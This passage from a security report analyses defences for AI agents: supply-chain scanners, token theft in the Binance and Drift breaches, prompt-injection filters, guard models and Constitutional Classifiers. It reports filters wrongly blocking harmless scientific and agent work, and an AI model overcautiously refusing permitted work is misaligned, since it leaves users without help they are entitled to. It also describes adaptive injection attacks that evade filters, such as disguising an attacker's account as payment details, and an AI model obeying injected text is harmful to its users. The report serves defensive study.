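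Different scanners look for different things. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final review classed as malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the access it requests, flagged only 14 of those 206. However, it flagged 19,209 of the 25,504 skills that the review classed as suspicious.

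These numbers show that the scanners disagree, but not which is right. A language model does the final review and reads the scanners' findings, so the review isn't an independent standard.

Yang and colleagues provide a better test of accuracy. They ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, after checking the labels of the real skills by hand. The best scanner in use at a skill market missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. A community-made scanner, skill-vetter, did better overall, missing 7.0% and wrongly flagging 6.3%.

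On a real market, harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a market has 10,000 skills and 2% of them are malicious, the rate in the Snyk audit. The best market scanner would catch about 190 of the 200 malicious skills but also flag about 1,740 benign ones, so nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. With skill-vetter, about three in four warnings would be wrong. On ClawHub, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had examined.

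Many false alarms happened because a scanner flagged a sensitive action, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed it for its stated purpose. In some misses, the scanner had detected the malicious behaviour but rated it too mild to block. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these errors, and its combined accuracy score improved in eight of nine settings. Some markets don't scan skills at all, including SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files.

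Scanners for MCP servers had similar gaps in 2025. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers and tested two scanners on them. One, mcp-scan, caught only four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It also had to start a server to scan it, so malicious startup code would run before the scan finished. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard reads the code and caught all ten servers with malicious startup code, but only four of ten with poisoned descriptions. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

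After the postmark-mcp theft, Snyk recommended mcp-scan to its readers, though it acknowledged that the attack was in the server's code. The version of mcp-scan that Zhao and colleagues tested would probably have missed the attack.

### Pinned versions

Pinning means installing one chosen version of a component and refusing automatic updates. On February 9, eight days before the tampered Cline release (version 2.3.0), Khan advised users to pin a known good version. Anyone who did so would not have received the tampered version.

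Pinning would have helped less with postmark-mcp. A clean version was the latest release for only about two days, while the malicious ones stayed on npm for about a week, so many users probably had no clean version to pin. In ClawHavoc, the skills were malicious from the start, so pinning one would have kept the malware in place.

A pinned component can also fetch new instructions from elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a website for agents, that re-downloads its instructions every few hours. The site's operator could change what every agent with that skill does without publishing a new version for anyone to review. About 2.9% of ClawHub skills depended on outside content that could control their behaviour. Users cannot pin an MCP server that runs on its provider's computers.

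Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. An OpenClaw user who pinned a version from before January 29, 2026 would still have the flaw that let a malicious link steal the gateway's token.

### Signatures and proof of origin

A signature shows who published a component and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance attestation links a release to the source code and the automated job that built it. After the incident, Cline adopted these attestations and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. A thief with an old token could no longer publish, and a release from outside the official process would lack an attestation. Plate advises users to watch for a release that lacks an attestation when earlier ones had it, though this helps only if they or their software check.

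An attestation shows where a release came from but doesn't show that it is safe. In the attack Khan described, the attacker's code would run inside Cline's own release job, so a tampered version built there could carry a valid attestation. Cline therefore also stopped its release jobs from reusing stored files, which closed that path but slowed its builds.

Signatures would have given little protection against postmark-mcp, because its publisher was the attacker and could have validly signed every version. They could have shown a user that the package did not come from Postmark, but only if the user knew what signature to expect. ClawHub had proposed signing but had not introduced it by June 2026, when Koc and colleagues described its checks. It also did not verify who its publishers were, so nothing in advance distinguished the twelve ClawHavoc accounts from honest new publishers.

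### Review before installation

A careful reader could have stopped many ClawHavoc infections, since the request to install an unknown program was in plain view. The harmful line in postmark-mcp was much easier to miss. It was on line 231 of the code, and a reviewer who had approved version 1.0.15 would have had to review version 1.0.16 too. Comparing each new version with the last makes repeated review practical. In both postmark-mcp and Cline, the harmful change was about one line long.

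Popularity is a poor substitute for review because attackers can fake it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their download counts and ratings. Choosing from a curated list seems safer. The Snyk audit found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, though the auditors warn against a direct comparison with ClawHub because they did not scan all of skills.sh. The drawback of a curated list is that it offers far fewer skills.

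Companies can also wait before installing a new release, so that others have time to review it. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged Cline 2.3.0 fourteen minutes after its publication, and the maintainers took eight hours to replace it. A company that waited a day before accepting new versions would never have installed it. A day would not have been enough for postmark-mcp, which went unreported for about a week.

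### Why a filter on the conversation misses these attacks

The Cline installation script ran in the package manager before anyone had started the agent, so a filter that reads chat traffic would not have seen it run. The ClawHavoc malware could also start outside that traffic, when a user pasted a command into a terminal. In postmark-mcp, a filter could have read the user's request, the model's tool call and the server's reply and found nothing wrong with any of them.

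The filter has a better chance of catching harm in text that the model reads. If it also covers skill instructions and tool descriptions, it can examine a suspicious step such as the upload for "validation", but like the market scanners, it would have difficulty judging whether the step is legitimate. A filter might also have caught the issue title that Khan used against Cline's sorting job, because that title was passed to a model too. Cline removed the job and plans to give any future automation read-only access and no ability to run commands.

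## Attacks that use the agent's own permissions

An attacker who holds a valid account or token does not have to deceive a model, because the agent, or the software that connects it to other services, does what that account or token permits. In August 2025, thieves used a chatbot's tokens to take customer records from hundreds of companies. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one step of the theft involved one of the company's internal AI tools.

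### How an agent gets its permissions

A person usually logs in with a password and perhaps a code from a phone. An agent that checks a mailbox overnight can't do that, so the mail service gives it a token once the user has agreed. The service generally accepts the token from anyone who presents it. In OAuth, an access token gives access to the service and often expires within hours. A refresh token lets the program get new access tokens without asking the user again, and it can last for months. A thief who takes a refresh token, along with any secret the program needs to use it, can keep renewing access until someone revokes it.

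Some agents act with the permissions of whoever is using them. An attacker who takes over a junior engineer's account can then use the agent to reach only what that engineer could, though the agent may search it much faster. Other agents use one account for the whole company, which saves administrators from setting up access for each employee. If that account can reach more than the junior engineer can, anyone who can give the agent orders gets that extra access. The agent is again a confused deputy, but the order comes from a genuine account.

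### The Binance theft

Binance published a short notice early on October 30, 2026, and a longer report on November 3. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report at length and uses its labels for the three employees involved, Engineers A, B and C.

The attack began in June, when Engineer A, who worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets, clicked a malicious search advertisement. It led to a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what Engineer A's job was and who else was on the team.

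In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a real recruitment site. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos to build trust. Near the end of the second interview, the attackers told Engineer B to download an "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer. The malware ran during setup and replaced part of a legitimate developer tool, and the computer's security software missed it. Engineer B also met the fictitious company's chief executive online, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The loss in the title is in Singapore dollars.

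On October 20, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of Engineers A and C. Engineer A's computer held a token for deploying containers on the company's servers.

On October 29, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers. The attackers then took other currencies, including bitcoin.

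Binance's own systems signed the transfers, so the attackers did not need to steal the wallets' private keys. Binance found no evidence that a key had leaked. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some money in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet and can pay out without a person's approval, so that customers can withdraw quickly.

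An internal alert about large transfers led Binance to suspend withdrawals, but some of the attackers' transfers still went through. Binance had to develop new procedures to revoke the authorisations the attackers had obtained, which slowed its response. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen by November 3, and Binance promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

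### What Binance has disclosed about the AI tool

Binance's October 30 notice, *Security Incident Update*, mentions an engineer's compromised laptop and a service container, but no AI tool. The November 3 report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of several techniques. The tool appears in the published timeline only on October 20, when the attackers moved from one engineer's computer to two others. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

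The published accounts do not identify the tool or explain how the attackers used it. It may have been an agent that could run commands on employees' computers. The attackers may instead have tampered with something the tool distributed to colleagues, which would make this step a supply-chain compromise. Or the tool may have helped them find passwords in internal documents. Binance has not mentioned prompt injection, but that doesn't rule it out. The new access controls suggest that the old ones were too loose, though the change may have been a precaution.

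Some coverage gives the tool a larger role than this. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. But in her timeline, they used it to reach the two developers' systems, then used stolen credentials to attack the wallet service nine days later.

Another explanation, that "vibe coding" caused the theft, has little support. Vibe coding means having a model write software and accepting the result with little checking, and the explanation appears in the title of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026). The closest support is in Greig's *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026), which reports that the engineer who downloaded malware in June was trying to install a popular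 AI coding tool. But the malware came from a tampered download, not from code that a model had written, and a search for any other popular program could have led to the same kind of download.

Binance promised a detailed technical post-mortem once it had verified the facts. The November 3 report is the fullest account so far, but it is provisional and describes what the "current investigation" indicates. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported on November 24 that the exchange had hired three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its procedures. Their reviews could explain the tool's part in the theft if Binance publishes them.

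### How much of the attack was new

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the Binance hack was the AI tool, which was the victim's rather than the attackers'. He lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which required a model.

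The published timeline supports him on this, since attackers have used tampered downloads and fake job interviews for years. But the AI tool, though the newest part of the attack, may not have mattered most. The attackers already controlled a computer inside the company when they turned to it, and an ordinary program for managing employees' computers might have worked equally well. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether they had another way to reach Engineers A and C. The deployment token's role is clearer, because the attackers used Engineer A's credentials to put their own program next to the wallet service.

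Segal also calls this the first large incident in the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an AI tool, because the thieves who used a chatbot's tokens in August 2025 were exploiting a product their victims had installed.

His company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so he has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his main advice doesn't depend on that product. He says nobody can offer a reliable way to spot a fake employer, and recommends running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete after use. He also urges companies to promise not to punish employees who report a bad download from a job interview. Otherwise, an employee who becomes suspicious may say nothing, because reporting the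 download means admitting to job hunting on a work laptop.

Stricter control of laptops would help too, but Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without interfering with work.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned it in 2025. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so that a promising conversation could become a sales lead. Drift therefore held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts.

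Google's threat intelligence team described the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025). From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, a group Google calls UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

Google assessed that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. They searched the exported records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests, so a stolen token for one service can lead to tokens for others. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

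Google found that the attackers had also gone beyond Salesforce, using tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On August 28, Google advised companies to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

In September, Salesloft published the findings of Mandiant's investigation. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment, where they took the customers' tokens. In both companies' accounts, the attackers did not need to send the chatbot any messages. Google also found no flaw in Salesforce's own platform, which had received valid tokens and returned the data they gave access to.

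Because the tokens were stored in one place, a single break-in at a supplier gave access to accounts at hundreds of companies. Central storage also simplified the response, because Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off this route for every customer at once. They did so on August 20 by revoking all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens, including the refresh tokens.

### What a text filter would have seen

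Nobody has rerun either attack with different defences, so any account of what would have stopped them is an inference from the published reports.

A filter on Drift's conversations would have had nothing to detect, because the attackers sent their requests straight to Salesforce and those requests contained no injected instructions. At Binance, the search advertisement, the job interviews and the coding assignment were outside any agent's conversation, and the final script ran with a stolen credential.

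October 20 is a possible exception. If the attackers typed requests into Binance's AI tool, a filter could have read them. But the requests would have come from a real engineer's computer, and a request to act on a colleague's machine may be normal for an internal tool, so a filter that judged only the wording might well have let them through. A record of which computers Engineer B usually worked with would probably have been more useful.

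### Permissions, token lifetimes and approval

Narrower permissions would probably have reduced the damage in both cases. A chatbot that records sales leads has little obvious need to read old support requests. A company that had blocked Drift from reading those would still have lost some contact details, but not the passwords in its support records. At Binance, the attacker needed only one token from one engineer's computer to place a new program where it could use the wallet-signing service. Engineer A may well have needed to deploy programs there sometimes, so removing the permission could have stopped legitimate work. Granting it only for scheduled deployments would have interfered less.

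Short-lived tokens would have given only limited protection. If the attackers stole Engineer A's token on October 20, a one-day token would have been useless by October 29, but they also controlled the computer and could have waited for the next one. Binance's response in June had the same limit. Changing the engineer's credentials made the old ones useless but couldn't protect the new ones from a second break-in. At Drift, short-lived access tokens would have made little difference to a thief who could renew them.

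Restricting where a token can be used can work better than limiting its lifetime. Okta, a company that sells login systems, was also a Drift customer, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta reported that the attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The restriction would not have stopped an attacker who sent requests from Drift's own servers. It would also have been a weak defence at Binance, where the attackers worked from employees' computers.

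Separate approval might have stopped the Binance theft before any money moved, but only if it had to come from someone other than the two wallet engineers whose computers the attackers controlled, or from a device the attackers had not reached. If Engineer C could have approved Engineer A's deployment with a click, the attackers might have both submitted the deployment and approved it.

People also cannot approve every payment. According to Donnelly, the wallet at the centre of the theft had processed more than 31 million transactions, 18.9 million of them outgoing. Binance could more easily have required approval for rare events, such as a new program gaining access to the signing service or a transfer far above the usual size. Drift's customers could likewise have let the chatbot add one lead at a time without approval but required it for exporting thousands of records.

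## Layers that read the traffic: filters and guard models

Filters are a convenient layer for text that passes to or from the model, since an owner can often add one without changing the model or its tools. They usually stop most known attacks in tests, but they do worse against attacks written to get past them, and many block harmless text that the agent needs. They are also little use against stolen access tokens.

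### What a filter reads and what follows a flag

In the email assistant, a filter could check the user's request, the messages a search returns, the tool calls the model writes, or the final answer. It can catch only attacks that appear in the text it checks. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on customer-facing agents. It checks the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Checking the request would miss an instruction hidden in a document that the agent fetches later, and the agent may already have acted on that instruction by the time the filter checks the reply. Pal and colleagues did not test the filter against indirect injection.

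Many filters score each piece of text on how likely it is to be an attack and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. One example is PIGuard, a small classifier trained to recognise injected instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) set it up to split every tool result into sentences, score each one and delete those it flagged before the agent read the rest. The paper also tested DataFilter, a language model that receives the user's request along with the tool result and rewrites the result to remove any injected instructions.

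A filter can also work while the model is still writing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained an output filter for Anthropic's chatbot that estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer. During one test, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after a flag, and at first it looked as though a participant had defeated the filter itself.

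Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so two filters are hard to compare unless they raise false alarms equally often. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks each one missed.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it deletes a sentence, the agent may lose the invoice number it was looking for. If it ends the task, the user gets nothing. Asking the user takes a moment of their attention, and passing the text to a slower, more accurate filter uses only some computing time.

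### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of legitimate inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the filter flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 legitimate inputs. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are real attacks.

More generally, let *a* be the share of inputs that are attacks, *c* the share of attacks the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate inputs it flags. The share of flags that are real attacks is

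*ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. In the example, catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 65%.

An attack rate of 1% is also high for many uses. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight in every million public web pages. At that rate, only about one in 7,000 of this filter's flags would mark an actual injection.

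False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task may involve many checks, so a filter that looks accurate on single texts can interrupt most long tasks. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless tool results and a task involves 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent.

### Agents with and without a filter

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a filter affects the utility of an agent running GPT-4.1. The agent performed 31 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates work such as banking and booking travel. A small classifier checked each tool result, and the software ended the task at the first flag. With no attack under way, the agent's utility fell from 85.0% to 50.4%. A false alarm rate of 10% per tool result would be enough to cause this drop if each task involved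 five results.

The classifier stopped many attacks, as measured by the share of the attacker's goals that the agent carried out at least once over repeated runs. Against a simple attack method, it reduced this success rate from 41.2% to 5.2%. Against a stronger method, which used the agent's earlier tool calls to improve the next attack, it reduced the rate from 69.7% to 21.6%. Limiting the agent to the tools it needed for each task lowered the success rate of the stronger method to 17.4% and reduced utility by only about three points.

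Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) got better results in *WebAgentGuard* with a guard model built for browsing agents. It reads the user's instruction, a screenshot and the page's text, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained it on web pages generated by GPT-5, with instructions inserted into about half of them. The guard runs at the same time as the agent, and the software holds the agent's next action until the guard approves. If the guard flags the page, the user decides whether to continue.

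VPI-Bench is a set of web pages with injected instructions that an agent can see on the screen. The table shows the attack success rate against two agents for each group of pages, and includes a comparison with GPT-4o as the guard.

| Agent | Pages | No guard | GPT-4o as guard | WebAgentGuard (larger version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-use with Gemini 2.0 Pro | Amazon | 96.5% | 22.8% | 0% |
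| Browser-use with Gemini 2.0 Pro | Booking | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Browser-use with Gemini 2.0 Pro | BBC | 84.2% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Amazon | 31.7% | 10.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Booking | 36.7% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | BBC | 16.7% | 4.4% | 0% |

Adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions barely helped, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the Amazon pages with the warning than without it.

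The zeros come from fixed attacks on models that are now old. When Chen and colleagues showed the guard the VPI-Bench attacks one at a time, it detected 87.6% of them. The attacks it missed may have failed in the full test because the guard checks again at every step, or because the agent didn't obey them. Adding a message that told the guard to report the page as safe mostly made the attacks easier to detect, but this was a single fixed message, and nobody revised it after seeing it fail.

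The published figures imply that the guard wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless pages in a test on popular websites. It caught 90.2% of attacks, and 91.3% of its flags were correct, but nearly half the pages in that test contained an attack. If only 1% of pages did, about one flag in ten would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates.

The guard reduced utility slightly on ordinary browsing tasks and more on shopping tasks, which take more steps. Letting the user dismiss a false alarm recovered part of the loss. The guard added little delay, since it took about 3.2 seconds per page while the agents took 5.4 to 7.7 seconds to choose an action. The owner still has to pay for a second model to read every page.

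A good result on one set of attacks may not carry over to another. Prompt Guard 2, a small filter from Meta, detected 92.8% of the attacks in the EIA collection but none of those in VPI-Bench. Its predecessor caught 93.4% of the attacks in Chen and colleagues' own pages, but only because it flagged most pages, including about 81% of the harmless ones.

### Attacks adapted to the filter

In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks had beaten 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

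AutoDojo automates this kind of test. It revises each attack over six rounds, using only whether earlier versions worked. Ma and colleagues used it on ten defences, four of which were filters. In one test, they protected an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard and attacked it in 389 cases involving banking, workplace messages and travel. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases without the filter and in none with it. But AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the filter, a rate similar to the fixed attack's without it. The filter also reduced the agent's utility when it was not under attack by more than a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

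That comparison is somewhat unfair to PIGuard, because it compares an adaptive attack on the protected agent with a fixed attack on the unprotected one. Results for an older model, GPT-4o-mini, allow a better comparison. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence, 33.4% with DataFilter, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with a classifier from the company ProtectAI. The filters therefore stopped between about a third and 70% of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have worked. They had looked much stronger against the fixed attack, which succeeded in 12.6% of cases with DataFilter, 0.0% with PIGuard and 7.2% with ProtectAI's classifier.

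ProtectAI's low figure came with a large loss of utility. Both it and PIGuard cut utility by a quarter to a half on every model in the main test. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks with no defence, 25.0% with PIGuard and 1.7% with ProtectAI.

AutoDojo gets past these filters mainly because they look for text that reads like a command. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed the fixed attack from the bill. The adapted version presented the attacker's account as ordinary payment details, so PIGuard did not remove it and the agent paid the attacker. This is close to data injection, where a filter would need the correct account details to detect the attack.

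Attacks succeeded more often when users made vague requests. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task and 54.2% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The second figure is based on only 24 cases from four tasks, but two of the three groups of tasks in AgentDyn showed the same pattern. For payments, users can reduce the risk by naming the payee and amount themselves, though this makes the agent less convenient.

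Even a filter that an attacker can evade may force the attacker to use less effective text. In a further test, Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo the reason for each failure and PIGuard's scores. AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting text past the filter and the resulting text was worse at directing the agent.

### A filter for one company's customers

Uber's filter has a simpler task because each Uber agent serves a known purpose. The company lists the requests an agent should accept, and a language model checks whether each message fits. The filter can also block requests that are harmless but outside the list, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice.

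Pal and colleagues built a benchmark of about 2,000 messages to test this approach. A model that had only a general description of the agent approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of accepted requests, which the researchers revised once after studying the errors, it wrongly approved only 4.7%. False alarms stayed at about 3.6%. Adding a second list of forbidden requests reduced wrong approvals to 2.0% but raised false alarms to 8.2%. The researchers labelled the messages using the same list of accepted requests that they gave the filter, so these results probably overstate its accuracy.

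In production, the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of illegitimate ones. It also rejects prompts that are too long for it, which make up 2.1% of traffic, before they reach the model. The figure for wrongly blocked messages presumably excludes these.

The filter runs twice in every exchange, and the customer waits for both checks. Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to take less than a tenth of a second. It achieved this partly by having the model write only one token, which allows or blocks the message. The server can also reuse most of its earlier work, because about 93% of the text the model reads is the same every time. A smaller model was slightly faster in early tests, but it approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests, compared with at least 99% for the model Uber chose.

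### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to stop users from jailbreaking a model to get detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of both for training the filters.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Anthropic then opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody got answers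 to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them using a single method for every question.

The first design had one filter for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation by disguising an answer so that it looked harmless without the question. They replaced the two filters with one that reads both sides of the conversation, which was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a cheaper filter in front of it that checks every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. The cheaper filter can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

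The final version uses a probe as its first filter. As a language model generates text, it computes thousands of internal values for each token. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Scoring a token takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations for a model of moderate size, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate guard model. The probe averages its results over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't cause a flag.

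In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second filter. The software then combined the two filters' results, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination worked better than either filter alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't see the model's internal values, so only the provider can add a probe.

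The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious weaknesses found | Requests refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
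| One filter reading both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a combined score | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing. Anthropic puts its extra computing at roughly 1% when it protects Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain because the counts of serious weaknesses are so small and the designs protected different Claude models. If the final system were no better than the first design, there would still be about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. No participant in the paid testing programme found a single method that beat the third design on every question, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

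Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, comparing it with the 0.38% figure from early 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Even at 0.05%, most refusals can be mistakes. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, and the filter caught 90% of attacks and wrongly refused 0.05% of other requests, only about 15% of its refusals would be correct, the same share as in the example with a 5% false alarm rate.

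The share of harmless requests flagged can also be much higher for some users than the average over all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of harmless or low-risk requests that the filters block to be sure of catching harmful ones. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model's measured score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% because of its protections.

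In another test of Fable 5, on long agent tasks, the software sent flagged tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that stayed with Fable 5 and 17.6% on those sent to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. The filters could hinder a researcher in biology or security much more than the overall refusal rate suggests.

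These filters do little against most prompt injection. They look for forbidden subjects, and an injected request to forward some invoices doesn't mention any.

### The model's share and the safeguards' share

AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any filter would have looked nearly perfect in that test. Comparing the same model with and without its safeguards is more informative.

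Anthropic has published a test of attacks on agents that operate a web browser. The attacker adapted to each model and had 100 attempts in every test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
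| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For an owner running Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards, switching to Opus 4.5 reduces the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%. Keeping Sonnet 4.5 and adding the improved safeguards reduces it to 1.9%, and making both changes reduces it to 1.4%. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the safeguards, which stopped 80–86% of the attacks that would have worked on each model. The earlier safeguards stopped only 5–22%, so an owner can infer little about a protective layer's quality from its presence alone. Anthropic's term "safeguards" also covers more than filters, so filters may not account for all of the reduction.

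In VentureBeat's figures, the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts by only about a quarter. These safeguards seem weaker, but this measure hides much of a layer's effect on each attempt. If a filter cut the success rate of each independent attempt by three quarters, from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 200 would fall only from 98% to 63%.

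The published injection results for Anthropic's largest models are better evidence about the models themselves. The company releases each one in two forms. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as the form for general use, with extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 as a second configuration of the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported safety results for Mythos 5 and applied them to Fable 5 "by extension". Fable's extra safeguards therefore can't explain the record result on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

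The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model or its safeguards stopped the attacks, and it is statistically consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. On Gray Swan's more general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

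## Layers that limit what the agent may do

Some protective layers restrict which tools the agent can call, when it must choose its calls, or what data a call may contain, without trying to recognise an attack. A rule that allows payments only to known accounts works the same way however persuasive the attacker's text is. Like filters, these layers do nothing against an attacker who has stolen a token.

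### Lists of allowed tools

The simplest rule is a list of the tools the agent may use for its current task. An agent summarising a report gets a tool for reading files but none for sending email. In the *VeriGrey* tests, such a list did slightly better than a filter against the stronger attack and reduced utility far less.

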